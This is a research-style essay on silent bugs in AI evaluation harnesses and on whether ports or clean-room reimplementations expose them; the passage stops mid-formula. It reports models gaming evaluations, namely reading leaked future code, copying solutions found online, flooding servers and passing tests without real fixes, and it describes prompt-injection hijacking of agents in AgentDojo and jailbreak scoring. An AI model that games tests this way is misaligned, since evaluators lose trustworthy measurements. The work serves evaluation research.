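Having a different model review code can make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and correct each other's solutions without running them. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed hidden tests from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5's corrections fixed three of Claude's faulty programs but broke 13 working ones, which lowered the share of Claude's solutions that passed from 91% to 83%.

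A team that lets a second agent overwrite the first agent's harness takes the same risk. The team can avoid it by keeping both versions and investigating where they differ.

### When one model family writes the evaluation and its check

A team that uses one model for both the code and the check can still control what the model sees when it writes the check. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and asked each model to write tests. Writing a test is partly like writing a second implementation, because the model has to work out part of the answer again to give the expected result. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone, in a new session, caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code.

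Tests based on both the task description and the faulty code caught only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that a model relies mainly on the code whenever it is given the code.

If the same agent keeps revising both the program and its tests, it can make them agree without making either correct. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the failed programs had passed the agent's own tests but failed tests it had not seen.

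Zhong and colleagues found the same tendency in a test that resembles porting an evaluation. They gave four agents a written requirement and a reference implementation, and told them to treat the requirement as the standard. The agents' checks had to reject code that broke the requirement and accept code that met it in a different way. No agent's checks did both on more than 63% of the 291 tasks.

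The researchers then repeated 100 tasks with a reference implementation that broke the requirement. The share of tasks with correct checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the violation on 66% of tasks when it had seen correct code and on 33% when it had seen faulty code. When its checks rejected the reference, it usually attributed the rejection to an error in the checks. GPT-5.6-sol usually attributed it to an error in the reference and caught almost as many violations as before, but its checks now rejected the correct implementation on 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

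An agent that can read the original scorer while it writes a new one is therefore likely to produce a port, and it could easily copy the apology rule from the invented example. A clean-room version needs a new session with only the specification and no access to the original code or the web. This may not be enough for a well-known evaluation, because the model may have seen the published harness during training.

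The model being tested can also belong to the same family. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own company or family. Two scorers from the tested model's family could agree and still both miss its mistakes.

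Starting a new session may matter more than switching to another company's model, according to an experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small software services and wrote tests for them. A new session of the same model then wrote further tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Averaged over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults, and the new session's tests caught 95.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same job as the new session, also caught 85.1%.

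The comparison between companies is weak because it involves only one model from each. GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the task, and it used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with about 126,000 for Claude. Unlike the builder and GPT-5.5, the new Claude session also flagged gaps that the researchers had left in the specification on purpose, such as whether an empty identifier was valid.

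Sion and April's own harness had a silent bug. It ran every test without supplying any inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program, including correct ones. This affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. Tests from both companies' models ran through the same harness, so having a different model write the tests would not have removed the bug. The builder exposed it by refusing to change its code in response to the failed tests and explaining that the harness had called them without their inputs.

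## Which documented evaluation errors a second implementation could have caught

Researchers have documented many errors in AI evaluations, and these provide a more direct test of reimplementation than compilers or missile programs do. The question for each error is whether a second version of the evaluation would have contained it too. In most cases nobody wrote a second version, so the answer is a judgement based on how the error worked.

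Most of the best-known errors are in capability benchmarks, which test models on programming, mathematics or subject knowledge. Safety evaluations run on the same kinds of harness and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Scorers and shared libraries

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how many words and phrases a machine-written summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE and concluded that thousands of papers relied on nonstandard software packages whose defects produce provably incorrect scores. The total effect is hard to estimate because authors rarely name the package they used.

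Anyone could have exposed these defects by running a faulty package and the standard ROUGE program on the same summaries. But researchers generally import such packages as finished tools. Two teams that write separate evaluations and import the same faulty package will get the same wrong score. A port exposes the defect only if the new framework happens to use a different package. Even a clean-room author would normally import a library for a standard calculation, so a clean-room rule has to cover libraries as well as the original code.

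*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. Its developers had rewritten many of the tasks in a common format. When they reviewed 34 tasks by hand, they found that two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34. One grader ran each agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. Rewriting a single task would not have removed either bug if the new version still called the same grader.

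Other scoring errors come from code that searches a model's response for its final answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. Where they could, they stored the models' responses and changed one scoring step at a time, so any difference in scores had to come from that step.

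In one task from CTI-Bench, which tests knowledge of security threats, the scorer left unreadable answers out of the calculation. Google's Gemma-4 answered 1,000 questions, and the scorer could read only two of the answers. Both were correct:

score among readable answers = 2 / 2 = 100%

score among all questions = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

A port would have copied the faulty division, which left out unreadable answers, and reported 100% again. A clean-room author who divided by the number of questions would have reported 0.2%, too large a difference to be chance. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability, since it got 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues ran the task in a harness that could read its answers. However, a second version by the original authors can easily repeat their mistakes. AthenaBench, a later benchmark from the same research group, also drops unreadable answers in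 one of its tasks. Counting them as wrong lowered the scores of nine models, by a median of 55.9 percentage points.

The prompt for another CTI-Bench task requires the model to give the severity of a software flaw as a string of codes on the last line of its response. The released scorer takes the last such string anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a string. Someone writing a new scorer from the prompt would probably have read only the last line, and comparing the two scorers' results answer by answer would have exposed the conflict.

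RedSage-Bench, another of the eight benchmarks, reports three scores for the same responses without identifying one as official. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Two careful programmers could choose different rules and publish results almost 80 points apart.

### Settings

Epoch AI found a configuration error in its own code. According to Aigazine, an online magazine, the organisation had been running GPT-5 at "medium" reasoning effort and publishing the results as "high". After the correction, both settings scored about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of tests. The high setting did only slightly better on the underlying tests.

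The right and wrong settings gave nearly the same score, so comparing scores from two harnesses would probably have missed this error. It would have been visible in the requests the harnesses sent, since one would have specified high effort and the other medium.

Berriche and colleagues found settings with much larger effects. SecEval, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, limited each response to five tokens. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any request with a limit below 16. Every request failed, and the harness passed the error messages to the scorer as if they were answers. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because some error messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

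RedSage-Bench had models stop at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before answering, so the harness had no answer to score. Dropping this stopping rule, allowing longer responses and removing the reasoning before scoring raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

A port would have carried over both settings. A clean-room author would have had to choose new ones and might have allowed longer responses, although five tokens is a natural limit for a test that needs only a letter. Each failure also affected only one of the ten models, GPT-5.4 in one case and Qwen3.6 in the other. If a team had compared two versions using one of the other nine, the scores could have matched and the team would have missed the failure. A comparison therefore needs repeating when the model or provider changes.

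CyberMetric, another test of security knowledge, gives the clearest example of how a port and a clean-room version differ. Its paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the published code effectively chooses the most likely next token every time. Switching between the two settings changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points, and its answers to 274 of the 500 questions switched between right and wrong. A clean-room version written from the paper would therefore have disagreed with the original, unlike a port copied from the code.

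But documentation often lacks the information a clean-room author needs. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation. An author working from the documentation alone would have had to guess those 44, and many of the disagreements between the two implementations would have come from those guesses.

Some disagreements of this kind may never be explained. Epoch AI ran an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of three points. Anthropic, the model's developer, had reported 65%. Epoch AI thinks the settings were different but could not say which ones mattered, because organisations that run benchmarks often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. The second implementation revealed the gap, but outsiders could not tell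 whether either number was wrong.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks in a common harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On a set of 100 computer-security questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so models that ranked higher in the old ranking tended to rank lower in the new one. The researchers do not present their harness as the correct one. Some of its rules have reasonable alternatives, and the researchers measured how much these alternatives would change the results.

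### The environment

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix a real bug from an open-source project. According to NIST's *Background*, a page about cheating in evaluations, users of the benchmark discovered agents searching the project's history of code changes for information about later versions of the code. In some test environments, this history contained changes that programmers had made after the bug, including the fix.

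The effect can be large for a model that exploits the leak. IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, outscored much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that a developer then found the complete history in its test environment, and that the model had been reading existing solutions from it. By then, the result had attracted wide attention for several days.

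A port that reused the same environment would have contained the same history. A clean-room author might well have repeated the mistake, because Git copies the whole history by default. To avoid the mistake, the author would have had to realise that an agent might look in the history.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, looked for cheating by models in logs from evaluations it had already run. A language model searched the transcripts, and people checked every apparent case of successful cheating. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed two after finding a newer version of the code online, and its o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug properly. Claude Opus 4 saw some future changes, but never the fix it needed. These cases changed no model's score by more than about one percentage point, though CAISI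 warns that its search may have missed some.

The same loophole can therefore distort one model's result while barely affecting another's. NIST notes that this also makes comparisons unfair, because models that do the task as intended get lower scores. It mentions a way to measure the problem without a second harness, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly, so every pass was evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

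### Tasks and answer keys

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had a high error rate even though expert mathematicians had written and checked the problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Reviewers corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338:

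(135 + 12) / (338 + 12) = 147 / 350 = 42%

The error rate was similar in the most difficult tier, where 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal.

A second harness with the same answer key would not have found these errors. The equivalent of reimplementation here is having someone solve each problem again without seeing the answer. That used to require a great deal of work, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

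Models can provide some of these second solutions cheaply, but they also make mistakes. In the cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. The disagreements were useful for choosing which questions to check, but the key was usually right. An automated checker with access to a search engine examined 998 of the flagged questions, confirmed 238 errors in the key, and judged the key correct on 653.

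Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had several kinds of error. Each of its 89 tasks consists of an instruction, an environment, a reference solution, tests that grade the agent's work, and limits on time and memory. Before release, people and language models reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them. Within months of release, there were more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues used these reports, transcripts, reviews by AI agents and new runs of the reference solutions to find faults in 28 tasks. The repaired benchmark became Terminal-Bench 2.1.

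In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests did not match the instruction. One task asked for a faster database query, but its tests failed any agent that changed the database file at all, a requirement the instruction did not mention. A clean-room author writing new tests from the instruction would have had no reason to include that requirement, so the two sets of tests would have given different results for agents that solved the task but changed the file. A port would have kept the original tests, so this difference would not have appeared.

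Another 43% of the faulty tasks broke because a software package, website or online service had changed. Two versions that depended on the same website would both have failed. Rerunning the reference solution was much easier than writing a second version, and it caught all of these faults because each one also broke the reference solution. The remaining category, which affected 29%, was mostly memory, disk space or time limits that were too tight. A second author might have set more generous ones. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some tasks had more than one fault.

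Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of the benchmark. Some agents gained as much as 12 percentage points, but most gained less. The straight line that best fits the results is:

score on version 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on version 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve, and some of the repairs made the tests stricter. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Much of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50% once the tests accepted valid solutions.

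In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness, mainly because Terminus-2 was slower. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time. A team that treated every disagreement between harnesses as a sign of faulty code could have spent a long time looking for an error that did not exist.

### Safety evaluations

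In a safety evaluation, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. It would have been a serious mistake to cite GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% on SecEval as evidence that the model knew nothing useful to a hacker. Other errors make a model look more dangerous, or an attack more effective, than it is.

Automatic scorers have often overstated the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that existing scorers greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judges. Its explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. A model may stop refusing but give a useless answer, which a scorer that looks only for refusals will count as a success. The paper's own scorer measures both whether the model was willing to help and whether its answer was useful.

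*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. Its experiment included attacks that translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, with 50 requests tried on each of three models, for a total of 150 cases. A keyword scorer counted 144 successes (96.0%), a language model trained for scoring counted 94 (62.7%), and a third scorer counted 4 (2.7%). For one model, the researchers read 50 of the responses that the trained scorer had counted as successes. In 31 of them, the model had simply translated the request back into English.

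A port of the keyword scorer would have reported 96.0% again. If a clean-room author had used a trained scorer instead, the gap of 33 points would have been hard to ignore. But a team interested mainly in which attack was strongest might have felt reassured, because both scorers ranked this attack first out of eight. The third scorer ranked it last. If the third scorer was right, as the 31 translations suggest, a majority vote among the three would have chosen the wrong ranking.

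In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) published the most detailed record of silent bugs in safety code, drawn from their own work. They checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and seeing whether the scores changed when they should. They used 200 questions from each benchmark and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. While doing so, they recorded seven problems that could have changed their main findings.

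One documented error occurred in an evaluation using CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in how strongly they express a stereotype. The code marked the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so Mistral-7B's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when the model had in fact chosen the stereotype almost every time. The code also listed that sentence first in every pair, so a tendency to pick the first option may have contributed. This code was itself a new implementation of an existing benchmark, and the benchmark's usual scorer, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, would have exposed the error.

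The order of the options caused a similar problem in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A widely used version of the data lists the correct answers first, and an early run gave Qwen a perfect score. A second team that loaded the same data without shuffling the options could have got the same inflated score, even if it wrote the rest of the code independently. An older scorer for the same benchmark made the score too low, because it could parse only 44% of Qwen's answers and counted the other 56% as wrong.

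The researchers also wanted to know whether relabelling the options would change a model's answer. On two benchmarks, the new labels never reached the model because the scoring code built its own prompts and ignored the edit. Every "edited" question was identical to the original, so the model would have appeared perfectly stable. An automatic check reported that only 0.2% and 1.8% of prompts were unchanged, because it examined prompts from an older part of the program. A second harness would have exposed the fault if someone had compared the final prompts.

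One bug came in during a repair. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements, and the new scorer compared the probabilities of two labels, one for toxic and one for non-toxic. It asked only for the 50 most probable next tokens. On most questions neither label was among them, so the scorer treated both as impossible and chose the more common class. Edits to format and wording then had an effect of exactly zero, while edits meant to change the answer had an apparent effect of 0.2. The study's main measure divides the second kind of effect by the first, with a minimum of 0.01 in the denominator:

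0.2 / 0.01 = 20

The model would have seemed 20 times as sensitive to meaning as to wording, even though the scorer had barely used the model's responses. The researchers noticed the error only when they looked at the raw probabilities. A second scorer that requested the two labels directly would have given different results on many questions, but one that used a model service with the same 50-token limit could have failed in the same way.

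Li and colleagues also found an error in their own aggregation code, the same part of a harness where METR made its regularization mistake. An earlier version of their program estimated uncertainty by drawing random samples of the original and edited questions separately, when it should have kept each edited question with its original. For one model outside the main study, this gave an interval 26.4 units wide around an estimate of 9.5. They have not directly compared the two methods on the same data, so the size of the error is unknown. A second programmer who knew the standard method for paired data would have calculated a different interval.

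Their last problem was interpreting a result. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen's answers did not change when the researchers changed the group that a question mentioned. This could mean that the model was fair or that it was unable to do the task, since it answered only 34% of the questions correctly and guessing among three options would give 33%. A correct second implementation would have produced the same ambiguous result.

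CAISI found errors in two tests of hacking ability. Cybench uses challenges from past competitions, and agents had found a solution in a configuration file that should not have contained it. Agents had also found solutions online, three times with GPT-5 and once with o3. In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular known flaw in a server. The scorer checks only for an effect, such as the server no longer responding, and several models caused the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by flooding it with random data.

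These faults made the models look more skilled than the transcripts justified. A clean-room author might have avoided the leaked file by building new task files. The CVE-Bench problem would probably have remained, because a new scorer written from the same description would also have checked whether the server had stopped responding. Transcripts revealed all of these cases, as well as the refusals in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

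### Errors that nobody found

Someone noticed each of these errors and published an account of it, so these cases are a poor guide to how common errors are or to what share of them a second implementation would catch.

Many of the documented errors produced a number that looked wrong, such as a score of 0.3% for a leading model, a perfect 1.000 or an effect of exactly zero. An error that changed a compliance rate from 10% to 7% would have given nobody a reason to investigate. Grusky goes further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to tell correct ROUGE scores from incorrect ones after publication.

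The errors people find also depend on how they search. CAISI found cheating by searching transcripts for it, and reviewers of FrontierMath found faulty problems by checking the problems. Very few of the known errors were found by writing the evaluation again, so the list probably contains too few of the errors that reimplementation is good at finding. It also contains too few of the errors that reimplementation is worst at finding, which are those shared by every version of an evaluation, because the versions don't disagree and nobody has a reason to look.

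Two audits of Terminal-Bench give a rough idea of how much a single audit can miss. Before Buchanan and colleagues finished theirs, the Chinese AI company Z.ai had published a corrected version of the benchmark and identified 11 tasks with faulty instructions. The later audit included those 11 in its total of 28, so Z.ai's list had left out 17, though some of these may have broken only afterwards, when outside software changed. The AI reviewers in the later audit also missed some tasks. Their reported accuracy implies that they flagged 35, including 20 of the 28 that people eventually repaired.

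Capability benchmarks are also easier to check than safety evaluations. Terminal-Bench is public, and its users reported faults because they wanted their own agents to score well. Many safety evaluations use private tasks so that models can't learn them in training, and outsiders have less reason to complain about a score that makes a model look safe. A private safety evaluation may have no known errors only because fewer people have checked it.

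Two recent proposals would make the record of errors more representative. Li and colleagues want anyone who audits a benchmark for regulators to publish a history of every error, including how they found it, what the false result looked like, how much the error changed the result, and whether a repair introduced the error. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch AI had begun reviewing the quality of AI benchmarks in general. Unlike a collection of famous failures, such a review could show how often errors occur if the reviewers choose benchmarks before they know of any fault.

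### The cases by layer

The last two columns give the likely result of comparing a second version with the faulty one, answer by answer.

| Layer | Error | Type of evaluation | Effect on the result | Would a port expose it? | Would a clean-room version expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | Faulty ROUGE packages | Capability | Thousands of papers, total effect unknown | Only with a different package | Only with a different package |
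| Scorer | CTI-Bench leaves out unreadable answers | Capability | 100% instead of 0.2% | No | Probably |
| Scorer | Jailbreak scorer looks only for refusals | Safety | 96.0%, against 2.7% with another scorer | No | Only if it checks whether the answer helps |
| Scorer | CrowS-Pairs code rewards stereotypes | Safety | Strong bias looks like 99% fairness | No | Yes |
| Scorer | ToxiGen labels fall outside the top 50 tokens | Safety | False ratio of 20 | No | Probably |
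| Scorer | CVE-Bench accepts an overloaded server | Safety | Passes without the intended exploit | No | Unlikely |
| Settings | GPT-5 runs at medium effort instead of high | Capability | Almost none | No | Only by comparing requests |
| Settings | SecEval allows five tokens | Capability | 0.3% instead of 81.4% | No | Probably |
| Settings | CyberMetric's code differs from its paper | Capability | 40 points for one model | No | Yes |
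| Environment | SWE-bench contains future code | Capability | Inflated score for IQuest-Coder | No | Unlikely |
| Environment | Cybench solution in a configuration file | Safety | Passes without solving the challenge | No | Possibly |
| Task data | FrontierMath problems contain errors | Capability | 147 of 350 problems affected | No | No |
| Task data | Terminal-Bench tests add hidden requirements | Capability | Part of a gain of up to 12 points after repairs | No | Probably |
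| Task data | Terminal-Bench tasks depend on outside software that changed | Capability | 12 of 89 tasks affected | No | Unlikely |
| Aggregation | Li and colleagues' program separates paired questions | Safety | Misleading interval, size of error unknown | No | Probably |

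## What rebuilding existing evaluations has turned up

Three projects have rebuilt existing AI evaluations. Volunteers ported dozens of published tests into a shared collection called Inspect Evals. US government staff reworked AgentDojo, a test of whether AI agents can be hijacked. METR moved its time-horizon measurements to a new harness. All three started from existing code or tasks, so none was a clean-room reimplementation. Each project found faults, but there is little published evidence linking a fault to a difference between two versions' scores.

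### Volunteer ports

Inspect Evals began in 2024 with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute and two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It includes hacking tests such as Cybench and tests of safeguards such as AgentHarm. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the collection now has more than 200 tasks, though one evaluation can contain several.

Abbas and colleagues describe how volunteers port an evaluation, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten under a project manager. Each volunteer first writes a plan that covers what the evaluation measures, how it scores answers and how to verify the new version. Volunteers then check each other's work in pairs, using part of the data. Automated tests cover the tools and scorers, and someone reads the logs to check that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks.

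Most of these steps check the port for mistakes. The comparison with published results, which the port should match to within 5%, is the step that could expose a mistake in the original. Abbas and colleagues report that larger deviations are fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the temperature or the exact model version. A deviation therefore tends to prompt a search for missing settings. They also name "buggy reference implementations" as one of the main obstacles to their work, which confirms that original code contains bugs. But they give no examples and no count, so their report doesn't show how many of those bugs a port exposes.

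Cost also limits the comparison. Volunteers run the whole dataset when they can afford to, but often run only a random 10 to 20% of it, or as much as $100 will buy. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. On difficult agent tasks, a model may not complete any of the sample. Its score of zero would then match a reference score of zero even if the port were broken, so volunteers have to read the logs to check whether a fixable problem stopped the agent.

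Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, an older guide, also tells contributors to look for existing versions in other collections and invites them to "import or adapt code", with credit to the source.

MASK tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie. Inspect Evals' *MASK* lists results from a port of the test, run on 300 of its 1,000 records, beside figures from a public leaderboard, but doesn't explain why they differ. GPT-4o's honesty score was 62.9% in the port and 60.1% on the leaderboard. GPT-4.1's was 57.9% in the port and 51.1% on the leaderboard, a larger gap than the choice of 300 records would usually produce.

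By default, the port also uses the same two judge models as the original paper. Their verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Comparing the two versions' scores would not reveal a consistent error in those verdicts.

Ports can introduce their own bugs. The jailbreak test StrongREJECT uses a language model as its scorer. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* records a fix on February 12, 2026, to how the port chose that model. Before the fix, the port didn't default to the model Inspect sets aside for grading when a user hadn't named one. The record doesn't include the effect on scores. The port also skips any response whose grade it can't read, much as CTI-Bench left out unreadable answers.

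Fixes like this can also leave two teams running different versions of a test under the same name. Each task in Inspect Evals now has a version number that changes whenever an update could alter the results. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, as its example. One update dropped a competition that was no longer available, and the next gave models more time. A newer model might score higher than an older one only because it had that extra time.

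### How the rules changed

Later rules made the score comparison smaller and added other checks. The instructions for AI coding agents in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* call for running each model on the full dataset or $5 worth of computing, whichever is cheaper. They recommend three models from at least two companies and set a minimum of 20 questions, which is far too few to detect a deviation of five percentage points.

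The new checks rely on transcripts. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires analysing all of each model's transcripts, or a random 100 if a model has more than that. The standard searches look for refusals, reward hacking, correct answers in the wrong format, and outside failures such as network problems. These searches could find a problem like B4's refusals in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The checklist also requires a report on whether the evaluation measures what it is said to measure.

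Inspect Evals has since stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Developers now keep the code themselves and list their evaluations in a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these outside evaluations as "fairly minimal". Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still recommends the older quality standards for self-review, but the project no longer enforces them. Since the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23, only approved contributors can change the existing code. Anyone else who finds a problem has to report it and upload logs that show it.

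The register makes evaluations easier to find, but it may lead to fewer reimplementations, because a developer can list the original code without anyone having to port it or match its results.

Errors in the existing ports could spread widely. Arcadia Impact's funding proposal, *inspect evals*, lists the UK AI Security Institute, METR, RAND and CAISI among their users. If two of these organisations publish the same score, they may have run the same port.

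### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo to test agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask who is coming to an event, and a message the agent reads might contain an instruction to delete a file. Afterwards, the scorer checks the simulated email accounts, calendars and files to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

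CAISI reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that its staff spent several days improving AgentDojo. They created a fork (a modified copy of the code) that fixes various bugs in the scenarios, connects to Inspect and adds new attacks, such as stealing all of a user's cloud files. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, published under CAISI's earlier name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, adds that the staff removed some low-quality tasks and that AgentDojo's developers have adopted most of the bug fixes.

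Neither account names the bugs or compares scores before and after the fixes. CAISI does report two large increases in successful attacks, but they came from new attacks and repeated attempts. Its staff worked with the UK institute to write new attacks against one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best old one. A faithful second implementation of the original AgentDojo would have produced the same 11%. On a separate set of five attacks, trying each one 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

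*Recent Releases of agentdojo*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes, gives more detail about what was wrong with the code. One release corrected the scoring checks for two attacks in the office environment. In some unusual cases, one of these checks recorded an attack as failed even though the agent had carried out the attacker's instructions, so the agent looked safer than it was. Another release fixed a calendar tool that calculated the wrong end time for some rescheduled meetings. A third fixed several scoring checks after one user filed seven reports.

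Someone writing a clean-room implementation might well have avoided the calendar bug, and would probably have written the faulty scoring check differently. But according to the notes, these fixes came from the developers and from people who used the code. The notes don't include any mention of a second implementation or show which fixes came from the US fork. Some later repairs to the tasks seem to have come from the UK, judging by two contributors' usernames.

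### AgentDojo's port and the original leaderboard

Inspect Evals has its own port of AgentDojo, which includes the US additions. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* compares it with the original leaderboard on two models:

| | GPT-4o, leaderboard | GPT-4o, port | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaderboard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 69.1% | 68.8% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
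| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.1% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.7% | 31.4% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o completed almost exactly the same share of tasks in both versions, but the share of successful attacks, which is the safety result, was 16 points lower in the port. Checking task completion alone would have missed this difference. The margin of error on the port's figure is only 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

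Inspect Evals doesn't give a cause, but the published numbers suggest one. Each case pairs a user's task with an attack, and the port's four standard environments contain:

(40 × 14) + (20 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 944 cases

The leaderboard figures can't have come from 944 cases, but they all fit 629. GPT-4o's 47.69% on the leaderboard is 300 of 629 cases, and its 31.4% in the port is about 296 of 944. Nearly the same number of attacks may therefore have succeeded against GPT-4o in both versions. The port's percentage would then be lower because it includes about 300 more cases, in which most attacks failed.

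This explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. Successful attacks against it rose from 46 to about 80, so at least some of the added or altered cases must have worked. The port also uses Inspect's code to run the agent and its tools, which could change how a model responds to an attack. Running both versions on the same cases would show how much of the gap comes from the harness rather than the choice of cases.

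If the choice of cases explains most of the difference in scores, neither version has a bug. The mistake would be to use the leaderboard figure as a reference result, because the test had grown by half since then.

### METR's new harness

For the time-horizon estimates it released in January 2026, METR switched its evaluation harness from Vivaria, which its staff had built, to Inspect. It also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It generally removed or updated tasks because their instructions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack, or their scoring code had errors. METR doesn't say how many tasks had each problem.

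The new estimates differed considerably for some models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. With two changes at once, these figures can't show whether the harness or the tasks were responsible. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses:

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
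|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

METR also compared each model's success rate task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's prompts and agent loop probably suited them slightly better. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was a third longer with Inspect. This suggests that a difference of that size in time horizon can arise by chance.

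Only three tasks had significantly different success rates in the two harnesses, and METR found nothing systematic when it looked more closely at the outliers. It then ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses and got very similar time horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and chance.

This is the most careful of the three comparisons. It gives good evidence that the move did not break anything, but much weaker evidence that the tasks themselves were right, because a scoring error in an old task would normally have affected the results from both harnesses in the same way. METR reports finding such errors when it revised the tasks, and doesn't attribute any of them to the comparison.

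### The mistake that survived the move

METR gives the formula for the curve it fits to a model's results, which predicts the chance that the model succeeds at a task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The code fits h and β separately for each AI model.

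The code should have chosen the values of h and β that made the observed results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, it instead maximised:

C × Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²

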